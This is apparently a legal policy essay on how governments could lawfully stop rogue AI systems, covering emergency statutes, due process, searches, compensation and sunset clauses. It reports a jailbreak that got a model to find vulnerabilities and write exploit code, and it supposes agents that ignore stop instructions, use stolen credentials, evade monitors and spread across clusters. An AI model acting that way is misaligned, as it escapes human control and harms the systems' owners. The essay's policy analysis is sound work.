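The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are separated by 16 others in the statute. The majority replied that a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax. None of the nine verbs in the relevant passage, which include "compel" and "prohibit", concerns raising revenue. When Congress wants a president to set tariffs, it grants that power explicitly and limits it.

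Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires a president who claims a power of great economic or political importance to point to clear authorization from Congress. They wrote that emergency statutes are no exception. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation and did not join that part of the opinion, so it isn't binding. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) suggests that the ruling made the doctrine look more tenuous.

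An order to stop using a model is closer to IEEPA's wording than a tariff is, because the statute lists both "prohibit" and "use." If a Chinese company's agent were attacking American hospitals from servers it had rented in Oregon, an IEEPA order against that company would have a good chance of surviving in court. An order switching off an American model for American users would be much less likely to survive, because the majority read the statute's nine verbs as tools for sanctioning foreign actors or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce.

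The Court decided what IEEPA permits, but not whether either emergency was genuine. A company fighting a shutdown under a standing emergency should therefore expect to argue about the scope of the power, and may fail if it argues that there is no emergency.

Much can also happen before a court rules. In this case, the government had already collected more than $200 billion in tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review. It can refund that money, but it could not restore a hospital's records after destroying the only copy.

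### Emergencies declared when an incident begins

Congress wrote a more precise trigger for the electricity grid in 2015. Under 16 U.S.C. 824o-1, a grid security emergency is the occurrence or imminent danger of an electronic attack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a direct physical attack that seriously harms the reliability of critical electrical equipment. Once the president identifies such an emergency in writing, the Secretary of Energy may order emergency measures without notice or a hearing.

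This trigger has two features worth copying. It covers imminent danger, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not. It also depends on what is happening to the grid, so the president can act before anyone knows whether a foreign state, a gang or an AI system is responsible.

The word "malicious" is a weakness, however. If an agent disrupts a power company's controls while trying to finish a harmless task, and no person intended the disruption, a lawyer could argue that nobody acted maliciously. "Unauthorized", judged by the owner's-permission test, would be safer.

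The Secretary's orders can bind owners, operators and users of critical electrical infrastructure. A data center connected to such infrastructure is arguably a user. If an AI system in the data center were attacking the grid, the Secretary might already be able to order the center's electricity cut off, which is close to the measure Vermeer preferred. Congress probably did not have this use in mind, and the Secretary could not rely on the same authority if the system attacked a bank instead.

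Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. An emergency includes any event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to welfare includes loss of life and the disruption of communications, money supplies or health services. The government may make emergency regulations if such an event has occurred or is about to, if the need is urgent, and if existing law might not be effective enough or would risk serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating or destroying property.

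A rogue system that was crippling hospitals would meet this test, while one that had only stolen a few passwords would not. Requiring that existing law be inadequate is valuable because ministers must then explain why a more specific power won't do. The requirement also helps explain why governments have not used these powers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new statute instead.

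The Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which U.S. Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced in 2010, combined advance preparation with an emergency declaration. Owners of the most critical infrastructure would have prepared response plans. If somebody was exploiting a weakness in a way that threatened that infrastructure, or was about to, the president could have declared a national cyber emergency, and a federal cyber director could have ordered the owners to carry out their plans. The measures had to be the least disruptive feasible. Critics called the bill an internet kill switch. The nickname was unfair given these limits, but it stuck, and the drafter of any AI stop power should expect the same treatment.

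| Instrument | When somebody declares an emergency | What must be true | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13694 | Declared in 2015 and renewed yearly | A foreign person is responsible for serious cyber activity | The Treasury Secretary blocks property |
| Grid security emergency | During an attack or when one is imminent | The event seriously harms the reliability of critical electrical equipment, or is about to | The Energy Secretary gives orders |
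| UK Civil Contingencies Act | When the government makes emergency regulations | Serious damage threatens, the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough | Whoever the regulations name |
| 2010 cyber emergency bill | During an attack or when one is imminent | Somebody threatens the operation of critical infrastructure | A federal cyber director orders owners to act |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Never | A covered incident has occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security orders a company to act |

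China prepares for AI emergencies without declaring one. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and ask companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

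The list gives AI incidents a place in a system that already handles floods and epidemics, but it does not itself authorize anyone to stop anything. Zhang and colleagues consider the preparation underdeveloped, and find that existing measures mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want developers to commit beforehand to specific safety measures that apply once a model reaches a dangerous capability. They compare these commitments to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. A stop power is closer to a fire escape, and it is needed even if the safety measures are good.

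### The June 2026 directive against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government took two AI models offline without declaring a new emergency. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

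The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls after Anthropic refused.

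Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply and could not identify which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that the same standard, applied industry-wide, would halt nearly every new model, since no developer can prevent all such bypasses. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these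 tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the claim is specific enough for the government to check, and officials have published no contrary findings.

The suspension affected more than people chatting with Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that their software might be sending requests to the models automatically, so even a business with only American staff could lose part of its sales system because of a rule about foreigners.

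For four days, the public did not know what law the government was using. Bloomberg published the directive on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, although Perez describes it as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated. The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company privately that it now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

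The letter cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which allows a license requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the provision on military intelligence names particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign national.

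It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets the weights. The department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The government's best reply, as Harvard Law Review notes, is that a rival can train its own model on a large number of answers, so access may eventually give away the technology.

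A standing emergency would not have solved the problem. IEEPA restricts the government's power over "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The government has a second technology emergency, which President Trump declared in 2019 in Executive Order 13873 and renewed in the Federal Register's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026). But Harvard Law Review notes that this emergency is meant to keep out risky foreign technology, while the June directive tried to stop American technology from leaving the country.

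On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the directive. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30 and also confirmed the change on X, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable returned to users around the world the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to watch for security problems, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards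 for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The models came back a week into the lawsuit, before any court had decided whether the order was lawful.

### When a general power stands in for a specific one

The government was worried about a bypass, but it used an export law, which distorted the order. Under the letter's terms, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who was trying to close the bypass would have needed a license, while an American criminal could have kept using Fable to look for vulnerabilities.

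The evidence was also weaker because neither provision in the letter requires officials to determine whether a model's safeguards have failed or how much damage could follow. Officials therefore never had to make a finding on the point the two sides disputed. Under a specific statute, they would have known what they had to prove, and Anthropic would have known what it had to rebut.

The same is true of the restart. Fixing the bypass is a sensible condition for bringing a model back, but helping to write standards for future models has little to do with whether this one was safe. A company whose main product is offline would find it hard to refuse. Rozenshtein wrote in June that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive had called for much the same thing, including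 protection against political favoritism.

The Commerce Department's power did have the advantage of being fast and reversible. The models went down within hours, and officials could let them return without new legislation. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which is highly critical of the order, calls export controls "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. An official who believed the threat was serious would naturally choose the fastest instrument.

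The AI Kill Switch Act might not have changed her choice. A user who tricks a model into revealing a vulnerability has not sabotaged a shutdown, and the model has not concealed anything from a monitor. Nobody had reported ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The government would have had to strain to argue that a model answering a question was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Congress may well decide to cover bypasses and rogue systems in separate laws.

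### The case for a standing emergency

The obvious argument for declaring the emergency in advance is speed. Once reached, the president can sign a declaration in a minute, but lawyers have to draft it first, and agencies may argue over the wording. If that takes six hours, the delay is almost half the time OpenAI's agents needed to spread through Hugging Face's clusters.

A standing emergency, however, removes only the first step, the declaration itself. Under Executive Order 13694, the Treasury still has to make a finding about each person it sanctions. In July, officials would have had four days between Hugging Face's announcement and learning whose agents were involved, so spending six hours on a declaration would not have held them up. A standing emergency saves the most time when officials already know which system to stop. A factual trigger saves the same six hours without any declaration.

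Supporters can also argue that declaring an emergency in advance gives companies public notice. Anthropic learned from a private letter that export law might apply to people using its models. A president who declared an AI emergency in advance would have to publish it and name the statutes he meant to use, and companies could challenge it or prepare for it. He would also find it harder to design the rules around a company he dislikes, because he would not yet know which company they would hurt. But a statute that lists the acts that trigger a shutdown would give developers clearer notice, because a published emergency would not specify which acts by their agents will lead to one.

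Officials could use the time to rehearse, draft orders, collect telephone numbers and check whether a company's off switch works. These things are worth doing, but none of them requires an emergency. The Energy Department published its procedures for grid emergency orders in 2018 without waiting for an attack on the grid, and China's guidelines recommend that companies prepare in ordinary times.

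The best argument for a standing emergency is that a president can declare one without new legislation. Congress has not passed the AI Kill Switch Act, and Executive Order 14409 has no trigger. If the president believed that a catastrophe was likely next month, a declaration under IEEPA would at least let him freeze foreign assets and forbid some foreign dealings, though these powers fall far short of the power to stop a rogue system.

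### The case against it

An emergency declaration is supposed to warn officials and the public that the government is using exceptional powers for a short time, but it stops working as a warning if it never ends. Presidents have called the foreign cyber threat "unusual and extraordinary" every year since 2015. The threat is certainly serious, but after more than eleven years it is hard to call it unusual. If an AI emergency were always in force, an official deciding whether to suspend a hospital's scheduling agent would learn nothing from the declaration.

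Standing emergencies can also take the place of proper legislation. After the main export-control statute lapsed in 2001, presidents kept its regulations in force under IEEPA until Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018. The arrangement lasted 17 years partly because it was convenient.

Pretext is a more serious danger. Once an emergency exists, the government needs only to connect its next action to that emergency, and even a weak connection may be enough. The June directive shows how quickly people suspect pretext even without an emergency. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were already in court. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, complained that officials had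 used a mechanism designed for foreign adversaries against a model the government had reviewed before launch.

The security concern may still have been real. The report came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little reason to hurt it, and the government lifted the controls in under three weeks. But without a public finding, outsiders cannot tell a genuine emergency from a political one. A standing declaration would make this worse, because officials could cite it when asked for their reasons.

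A declaration can also make available powers unrelated to the original problem. More than a hundred American statutory powers become available in a national emergency. One, in the Communications Act of 1934, allows the president to close radio stations. The National Emergencies Act requires the president to name the powers he is using, but he can name more later.

Congress has little ability to end an emergency that a president wants to keep. It must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so just over a third of either house can keep the emergency in place. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him.

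### Which design suits a rogue AI system

A factual trigger is the best choice for the four acts in the conduct test. The official already has to establish that a system has ignored a stop instruction or used a stolen credential. Requiring the president to declare an emergency as well would delay the official without improving the evidence.

A declaration makes more sense for measures that would affect millions of people who have nothing to do with the system, such as cutting power to a group of data centers. An elected president should take public responsibility for those measures, as he does under the grid statute. He should declare the emergency when the incident begins or is imminent, and the law should require the declaration to state facts about that incident, so that he cannot sign a general declaration in advance and hold it for later use.

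Congress would also have to stop officials from using a looser power whenever the new trigger was inconvenient. It faced this problem with wiretapping in 1978, when it made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means for electronic surveillance inside the country. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration wiretapped without court orders anyway, and argued that the 2001 authorization for military force had implicitly allowed it. In 2008 Congress added that only a statute expressly authorizing such surveillance could create another exception to the rule.

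A drafter could use the 2008 wording from the start. The clause might let the government order a halt to an AI system inside the United States on grounds of danger only under the new statute or another that expressly mentions such orders. Export controls would still apply to real exports, such as sending a model's weights abroad, and courts could still grant injunctions. The government would lose some flexibility against threats that the new trigger missed. That loss is acceptable only if the statute also includes the short pause for unforeseen dangers, because an official who has no lawful way to stop a catastrophe will look for a way around the law.

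## Constitutional limits on acting before a hearing

Even if Congress worded a new stop power carefully, companies would challenge it under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. Due process ordinarily requires some kind of hearing before the government takes away anything substantial. But for more than a century, courts have let officials act first and hold the hearing later when waiting would put people in danger. Two of the main cases concern poultry and coal mines, and a drafter can learn from them which features of a law persuaded the judges.

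### Seizing food before a hearing

In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago*, a 1908 U.S. Supreme Court case, a warehouse company challenged an ordinance that required city inspectors to seize and destroy rotten food at once. The company kept about $2 million of other people's goods in cold storage. In October 1906, inspectors demanded 47 barrels of a wholesaler's poultry, which they said had gone bad. The company refused, so the inspectors stopped all goods from entering or leaving the warehouse and threatened to arrest anyone who tried to move them.

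The company argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for three months in cold storage. The Court held that the city did not have to hold a hearing first. It reasoned that somebody would have had to guard the food during a hearing that might be long, and that it was largely for the legislature to decide whether the danger justified acting without one.

The owner's protection was that he could sue afterward, and the people who had destroyed his food would lose unless they convinced a jury that it was unfit to eat. An inspector in 1908 therefore risked his own money, but a federal official today usually doesn't. Under a 1988 statute, the United States replaces the official as defendant in most injury suits over her work, and it remains immune where she was exercising policy judgment. A drafter who relies on the 1908 case should therefore replace the missing safeguard,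 most simply with a right to payment after a mistaken stop. The 1908 opinion quotes a Massachusetts court that suggested a similar remedy for the owner of a horse killed on suspicion of disease.

The company's lawyer also complained that destroying the poultry would destroy the only proof that it was fit to eat, but the Court in 1908 allowed the destruction anyway. With software, an official can preserve the evidence by copying a disk before she wipes it. She may not need to wipe it at all, since an agent on a disconnected machine poses little danger. A court today would probably ask why she could not keep the disk until the hearing.

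### How the surface-mining law survived

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires the Secretary of the Interior to halt a mining operation immediately if a federal inspection shows both a violation of the Act or a permit and either an immediate danger to the public or significant, imminent harm to the environment. Congress wanted to prevent disasters like the one at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, where a dam holding back coal waste collapsed in 1972, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless.

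In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld federal inspectors' power to order a surface mine to stop work before a hearing. A district court in Virginia had blocked these orders because it thought the inspectors' criteria were too subjective. It noted that one company had suffered significant losses from three orders that were later reversed on appeal.

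The Court relied in large part on the Act's definition of imminent danger, which covers a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the permit area before anyone could correct it. Under the Act, death or serious injury is to be expected if "a rational person" facing the same conditions would not stay exposed to them for as long as the repair would take. The Court found this more specific than the wording of other emergency statutes that had survived legal challenges, including one that covered products "dangerous to health".

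The Court also held that the three reversed orders showed the review procedure worked. But it added that a pattern of abuse might present a different case, so an agency that kept losing appeals could put the power at risk.

The government may act before a hearing only if it gives the affected party a prompt chance to be heard afterward. Under the Act, the Secretary had five days to answer a request for temporary relief, and an order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine.

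### What a drafter can borrow from mining law

The definition's best feature is that it compares how soon the harm will come with how long the repair will take. A crack in a dam that might fail next year is not an imminent danger if the company can fix it by Friday. For AI, the definition could read: *the system's conduct can reasonably be expected to cause substantial harm to people or computers outside its operator's control before the operator could end it by ordinary means, and a rational person responsible for an exposed computer would not leave it connected for that long.*

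Anyone at Hugging Face who had known what OpenAI's agents were doing would have disconnected the affected machines. The customer-service agent that hands out refunds would not meet the definition of imminent danger, because it harms only its own company. A photo-sorting model with a broken off switch would not meet it either, although it could meet the conduct test by failing to obey a stop instruction. Congress could therefore follow the mining law and require both a listed act and an imminent danger. The official would also have to establish the danger, but in a real break-in that should take very little time.

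The rational-person test is harder to apply to computers. Almost anyone can see why people should leave a valley below a failing dam, but few people know what an agent with an administrator's password could do overnight. "A competent system administrator" would be better wording than "a rational person".

Mining law also offers some smaller provisions worth copying:

- A separate statute protects miners themselves. According to LegalFix's *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions*, an imminent-danger order under it must describe in detail both the danger and the part of the mine that people must leave. An AI order could likewise name the conduct, accounts and machines involved, whereas the June letter to Anthropic gave no details of the danger.
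- The same statute, in the U.S. Code, has a slower procedure for conditions that are not yet an imminent danger but that existing technology cannot fix. This resembles the combination of a narrow class for instant action and a broad class for slower measures.
- A surface-mining rule on FindLaw requires inspectors to order further steps if stopping work will not remove the danger. An AI company might have to cancel stolen keys and warn the hosts of any copies.
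- Under the 1977 Act, as printed by govinfo, a state normally has ten days to deal with a reported violation before federal inspectors step in. That wait ends if the person reporting it supplies adequate proof of imminent environmental harm and of the state's failure to act. An AI statute could give operators a similar period to fix less urgent problems.

### Weighing the interests in a commercial AI service

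Justice Powell's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) gives the general test for how much of a hearing must come before the government acts. A court considers the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Eldridge's disability benefits had been stopped without a prior hearing. The Court ruled against him partly because he would receive full back payments if he later proved he was still disabled.

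A company whose AI service goes offline is worse off in that respect, because nobody will compensate it for lost sales unless the statute requires it. A company that earns $500 million a year, spread evenly, would lose about $114,000 in a two-hour pause and $9.6 million in a week. Its customers might also move to a competitor. Powell noted that the possible length of a wrongful deprivation matters, so the argument for a hearing grows stronger each day the service stays down.

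The risk of a mistake depends on the trigger. In Mathews v. Eldridge, Justice Powell described the medical question as "sharply focused and easily documented", which made a live hearing less valuable. Whether an agent used a particular key at 3:12 a.m. is a similar question, because the answer is in a log. A hearing would be more likely to change a finding about the agent's goals, so a trigger based on conduct is also easier to defend in court.

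Even with a conduct trigger, the balance of interests favors requiring the official to phone the operator before acting, unless she cannot find the operator or the agent could do serious damage during the call. She might learn from the call that the agent belongs to a security tester the victim hired.

The government's interest is strongest while a system is spreading and much weaker once it is isolated. A court would therefore probably accept a stop of several hours without a hearing, but would expect a prompt hearing if the official wanted to keep a company's main product offline for weeks.

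The company's customers have less protection. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents had no right to a hearing before the government ended their nursing home's eligibility for public payments, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A hospital that depends on a stopped model would probably be in the same position, so if Congress wants officials to listen to the hospital, the statute would have to require it.

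### When vague wording becomes unconstitutional

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it covers, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it however they like. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, but less where a law threatens speech. A model's answers may count as speech, though courts have not settled this. The AI Kill Switch Act's large daily penalties might also lead a judge to examine its wording more strictly.

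A trigger that covers "any AI system posing a serious risk" is safer from constitutional challenge if the official using it must point to the particular system's conduct than if she must judge how dangerous that type of model generally is. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges applying that law had to imagine an ordinary version of the crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Court did not question laws that apply a similar standard to what somebody actually did.

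A shutdown order can make up for some vagueness in the statute. If the order requires a company to suspend three named accounts by 6 p.m., the company knows what to do before it faces any penalty. But the order doesn't prevent an official from using a vague trigger to target a company she dislikes. When the government acts directly, nobody has to obey an order, so the risk of such targeting matters more than whether the company knows what to do.

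### How much Congress can leave to officials

Congress cannot give away its power to make laws, but it can leave details to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld a fund, paid for by telephone companies, that subsidizes communications for groups such as rural and low-income households. The statute sets no figure for the companies' payments and requires only that they be "sufficient". The majority held that the statute gave the FCC enough guidance because it specified whom the fund should help and what sort of service it should support.

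The Court has struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935. One let the president ban certain oil shipments without specifying when he should. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". Notice & Comment, a *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, suggests the Court is losing interest in strengthening it, probably because the major questions doctrine now addresses many of the same concerns.

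A trigger that lists specific acts should pass this test easily. A trigger that let the Secretary stop any AI system "when necessary" would be much riskier, because the Court expects Congress to give more guidance when an agency's action could affect the whole national economy.

The case also helps with the annual updates in the AI Kill Switch Act. The Court accepted that the definition of a subsidized service could change with technology because the criteria for changing it stayed the same. The statute required the agency to "consider" those criteria. The majority read them as requirements that every service must meet, while the three dissenters thought the statute let the agency trade one criterion against another. The AI bill also lists factors for the Secretary to weigh, and a court could read that list either way. A drafter can avoid this ambiguity by allowing the Secretary to add only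 systems that meet specified conditions.

Private experts may advise the government but may not make the decision for it. This limit matters if a cloud company's certified detector can pause other companies' agents by itself, particularly since the cloud company may compete with those companies. An agency should set the rules for the detector and be able to overrule it. The limit does not stop a cloud company from suspending its own customers under its contracts with them.

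In a separate opinion, Justice Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should be even weaker in national security and foreign policy. He cited a 1794 law that let the president impose embargoes whenever he thought public safety required it. But no other justice joined his opinion, and a faulty agent that an American company runs on American servers is arguably a domestic matter. A drafter should therefore write the trigger to pass the ordinary test.

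### Shutdown orders compared with direct action

Due process and the limit on delegation apply whether officials order an operator to stop a system or stop it themselves, but courts may judge direct action more strictly. In *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980), which concerned the same mining law as *Hodel*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee pointed out that the government was only ordering operators to stop work, not taking physical control of their property. The government could not make that argument if its officials took over a server.

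| Limit | Shutdown order | Direct action |
|---|---|---|
| Due process | Applies, but is easier to satisfy | Applies, especially if officials destroy something |
| Vagueness | Matters most, because the company faces penalties | Matters mainly as a limit on the official's discretion |
| Delegation | Applies | Applies |
| Fourth Amendment | Does not limit the order itself, but limits inspections to check compliance | Applies to entering, searching or disabling a machine |
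| Compensation | The company would probably lose its claim | An innocent owner has a better claim but may still lose |
| Another country's consent | Usually unnecessary if a company stops its own system | Usually necessary for a machine abroad |

### Entering a host's machines

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. An official who logs in to a server to look for an AI agent is searching it, and if she disables the server, she is seizing it, even though the hardware never moves. The amendment protects businesses as well as households, and officials usually need a warrant.

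The mining cases are a poor guide here because mining, unlike cloud hosting, is one of only four industries that the Supreme Court has treated as so closely regulated that inspectors may enter without a warrant. Congress could require hosts to accept inspections, but it cannot exempt officials from the Fourth Amendment.

The emergency exception to the warrant requirement is more useful. *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) required warrants for routine housing inspections, but cited Chicago's seizure of food as an example of urgent action that needs no warrant. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Court held that firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant and stay for a reasonable time to find the cause, but that investigators who came back about three weeks later needed one. By the same reasoning, an official could enter a host's server while a rogue agent was running, cut off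 the agent and look for copies, but would need a warrant to return the next month and read through the files.

The exception also narrows when a judge is available by telephone. In April 2021, the FBI deleted malicious code, with a court's authorization, from hundreds of privately owned computers running Microsoft's email software without first asking the owners. Those owners were victims too, much like the host of a rogue agent. So the statute should let an official act without a warrant only when getting one would take too long to prevent the harm.

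An official may not need an emergency to justify entry if the host consents. But a host that lets her isolate one customer's server has not necessarily agreed to let her read that customer's files, and may not have the right to permit it. The statute should treat stopping a system and reading its data as separate powers, and normally require a warrant to read the data.

### Innocent hosts and compensation

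Like the Chicago warehouse, a host looks after other people's property and may not know that something is wrong with it. The Court described the closure of the whole warehouse as "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", though the company's lawyer had chosen not to press that point. For an AI statute, this suggests isolating one customer's virtual machine before cutting off a data center. The Court also treated the custodian, not only the owner, as entitled to challenge the seizure. A host should have the same right, especially if the agent's owner is missing or unknown.

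The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. When a rule limits how an owner uses property, *Hodel* lists three main considerations: the economic impact, the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. If the government took a company's model offline for a week, the company would still own the model and could sell access to it afterward, so it would probably receive no compensation.

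If an official wipes a host's server, the host has a more sympathetic claim for compensation but could still lose. In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), the government had seized about $150,000 of prescription drugs as evidence against a pharmacy. The drugs belonged to a wholesaler that nobody suspected of a crime, and they expired before the wholesaler could get them back. The Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals over large compensation claims against the federal government, held that the government owed the wholesaler nothing. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a Texas woman whose house the police had badly damaged while pursuing a fugitive. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that whether the government must pay when it destroys an innocent owner's property out of necessity remains an important and unsettled question.

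Congress can settle the question of compensation for AI by promising payment in the statute. The government should compensate an innocent host for repairs, lost data and interrupted business even if the official was right to act, because the host did nothing to cause the danger. It should compensate the system's operator only if the stop proves mistaken. Hosts would also be more willing to report a rogue agent if they knew they would not bear the cost of removing it. If the money came partly from the agency's budget, officials would have a reason to take the damage from each measure seriously.

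### Servers in other countries

Congress can authorize an official to disable a server in Brazil, but only as a matter of American law. It cannot consent on Brazil's behalf, and Brazil could treat the intrusion as a crime.

International law generally forbids a country from enforcing its laws on another's territory without permission. Governments disagree about how this applies to commands sent over the internet. Britain said in 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty prohibits every remote intrusion, while France said in 2019 that unauthorized entry into French systems could violate its sovereignty.

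The usual legal excuses for acting in another country without its consent do not suit these cases well. A country may take countermeasures against a state that has broken its obligations, but Brazil has not broken any merely because a company there rented a server to an anonymous customer. A country may also plead necessity if an essential interest is in grave and imminent danger and there is no other way to protect it. Necessity might excuse acting to stop an attack on the power grid, but probably not acting to stop the theft of a company's code.

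American courts may provide little protection to the owner of the Brazilian server. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to a search of a foreign citizen's property abroad when he had no significant voluntary connection with the United States. Any protection for foreign hosts would therefore have to come from the statute, which could require approval from a senior official and, wherever possible, the foreign government's consent.

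A shutdown order avoids much of this difficulty if the system belongs to an American company, because the company can switch off its own servers in Ireland without any American official acting there. The company might still break a contract or an Irish law. If the server belongs to someone else, the official should first contact the other government. Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, including the United States and Brazil, keep contact points open at all hours for urgent requests. While she waits, she could order American network companies to block traffic from that server, because blocking it does not require Brazil's consent.

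## Sunset provisions

A court is more likely to accept a stop without a hearing if the stop ends soon, so every order needs an end date. The power behind the orders may need one too. A sunset provision ends a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. In a law on rogue AI, it could apply to three things:

- a single order, such as an instruction to suspend one company's agents;
- the technical definitions, such as the amount of computing power that brings a company within the law; and
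- the authority itself, so that after a certain date no official may issue a new order.

An order, the law's definitions and the power itself need review at different times. The evidence for an order may be stale within hours, once the company has found and fixed the fault. A definition may last a year or two before developers start building systems differently. Congress would probably need several years of cases to judge whether officials use the power well. The AI Kill Switch Act sets a timetable only for its definitions.

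### Who has to act to keep a power alive

With automatic expiry, nobody can extend a measure, and an official who still wants it must start again with a new finding. With executive renewal, the president or a minister extends it by signing a notice. With legislative renewal, the power ends unless the legislature votes to keep it. The choice matters most when people disagree or forget to act, because it determines which side loses by default.

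| Design | Who must act to keep the power | Who must act to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | An official with a fresh finding | Nobody |
| Executive renewal | The president alone | Congress, over a likely veto, if the president keeps renewing |
| Legislative renewal | Both houses of Congress and the president | Nobody |
| No sunset | Nobody | Congress, over a likely veto |

Legislative renewal puts the heaviest burden on the power's supporters, since one chamber can end the power by refusing to vote on renewal. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) made such resolutions ineffective. If Congress wants final control over a stop power today, the most reliable method is to let the power expire unless Congress votes to renew it.

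### The periods in existing law

| Power | How long it lasts | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| US grid security order | 15 days | The president finds in writing that the emergency continues or the measures are still necessary, and the Energy Secretary reissues the order |
| UK emergency regulations | 30 days, or less if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them | Ministers make new regulations, which Parliament must also approve |
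| US national emergency | One year | The president publishes a notice |
| 2001 authorization for military force | No limit | Nothing |

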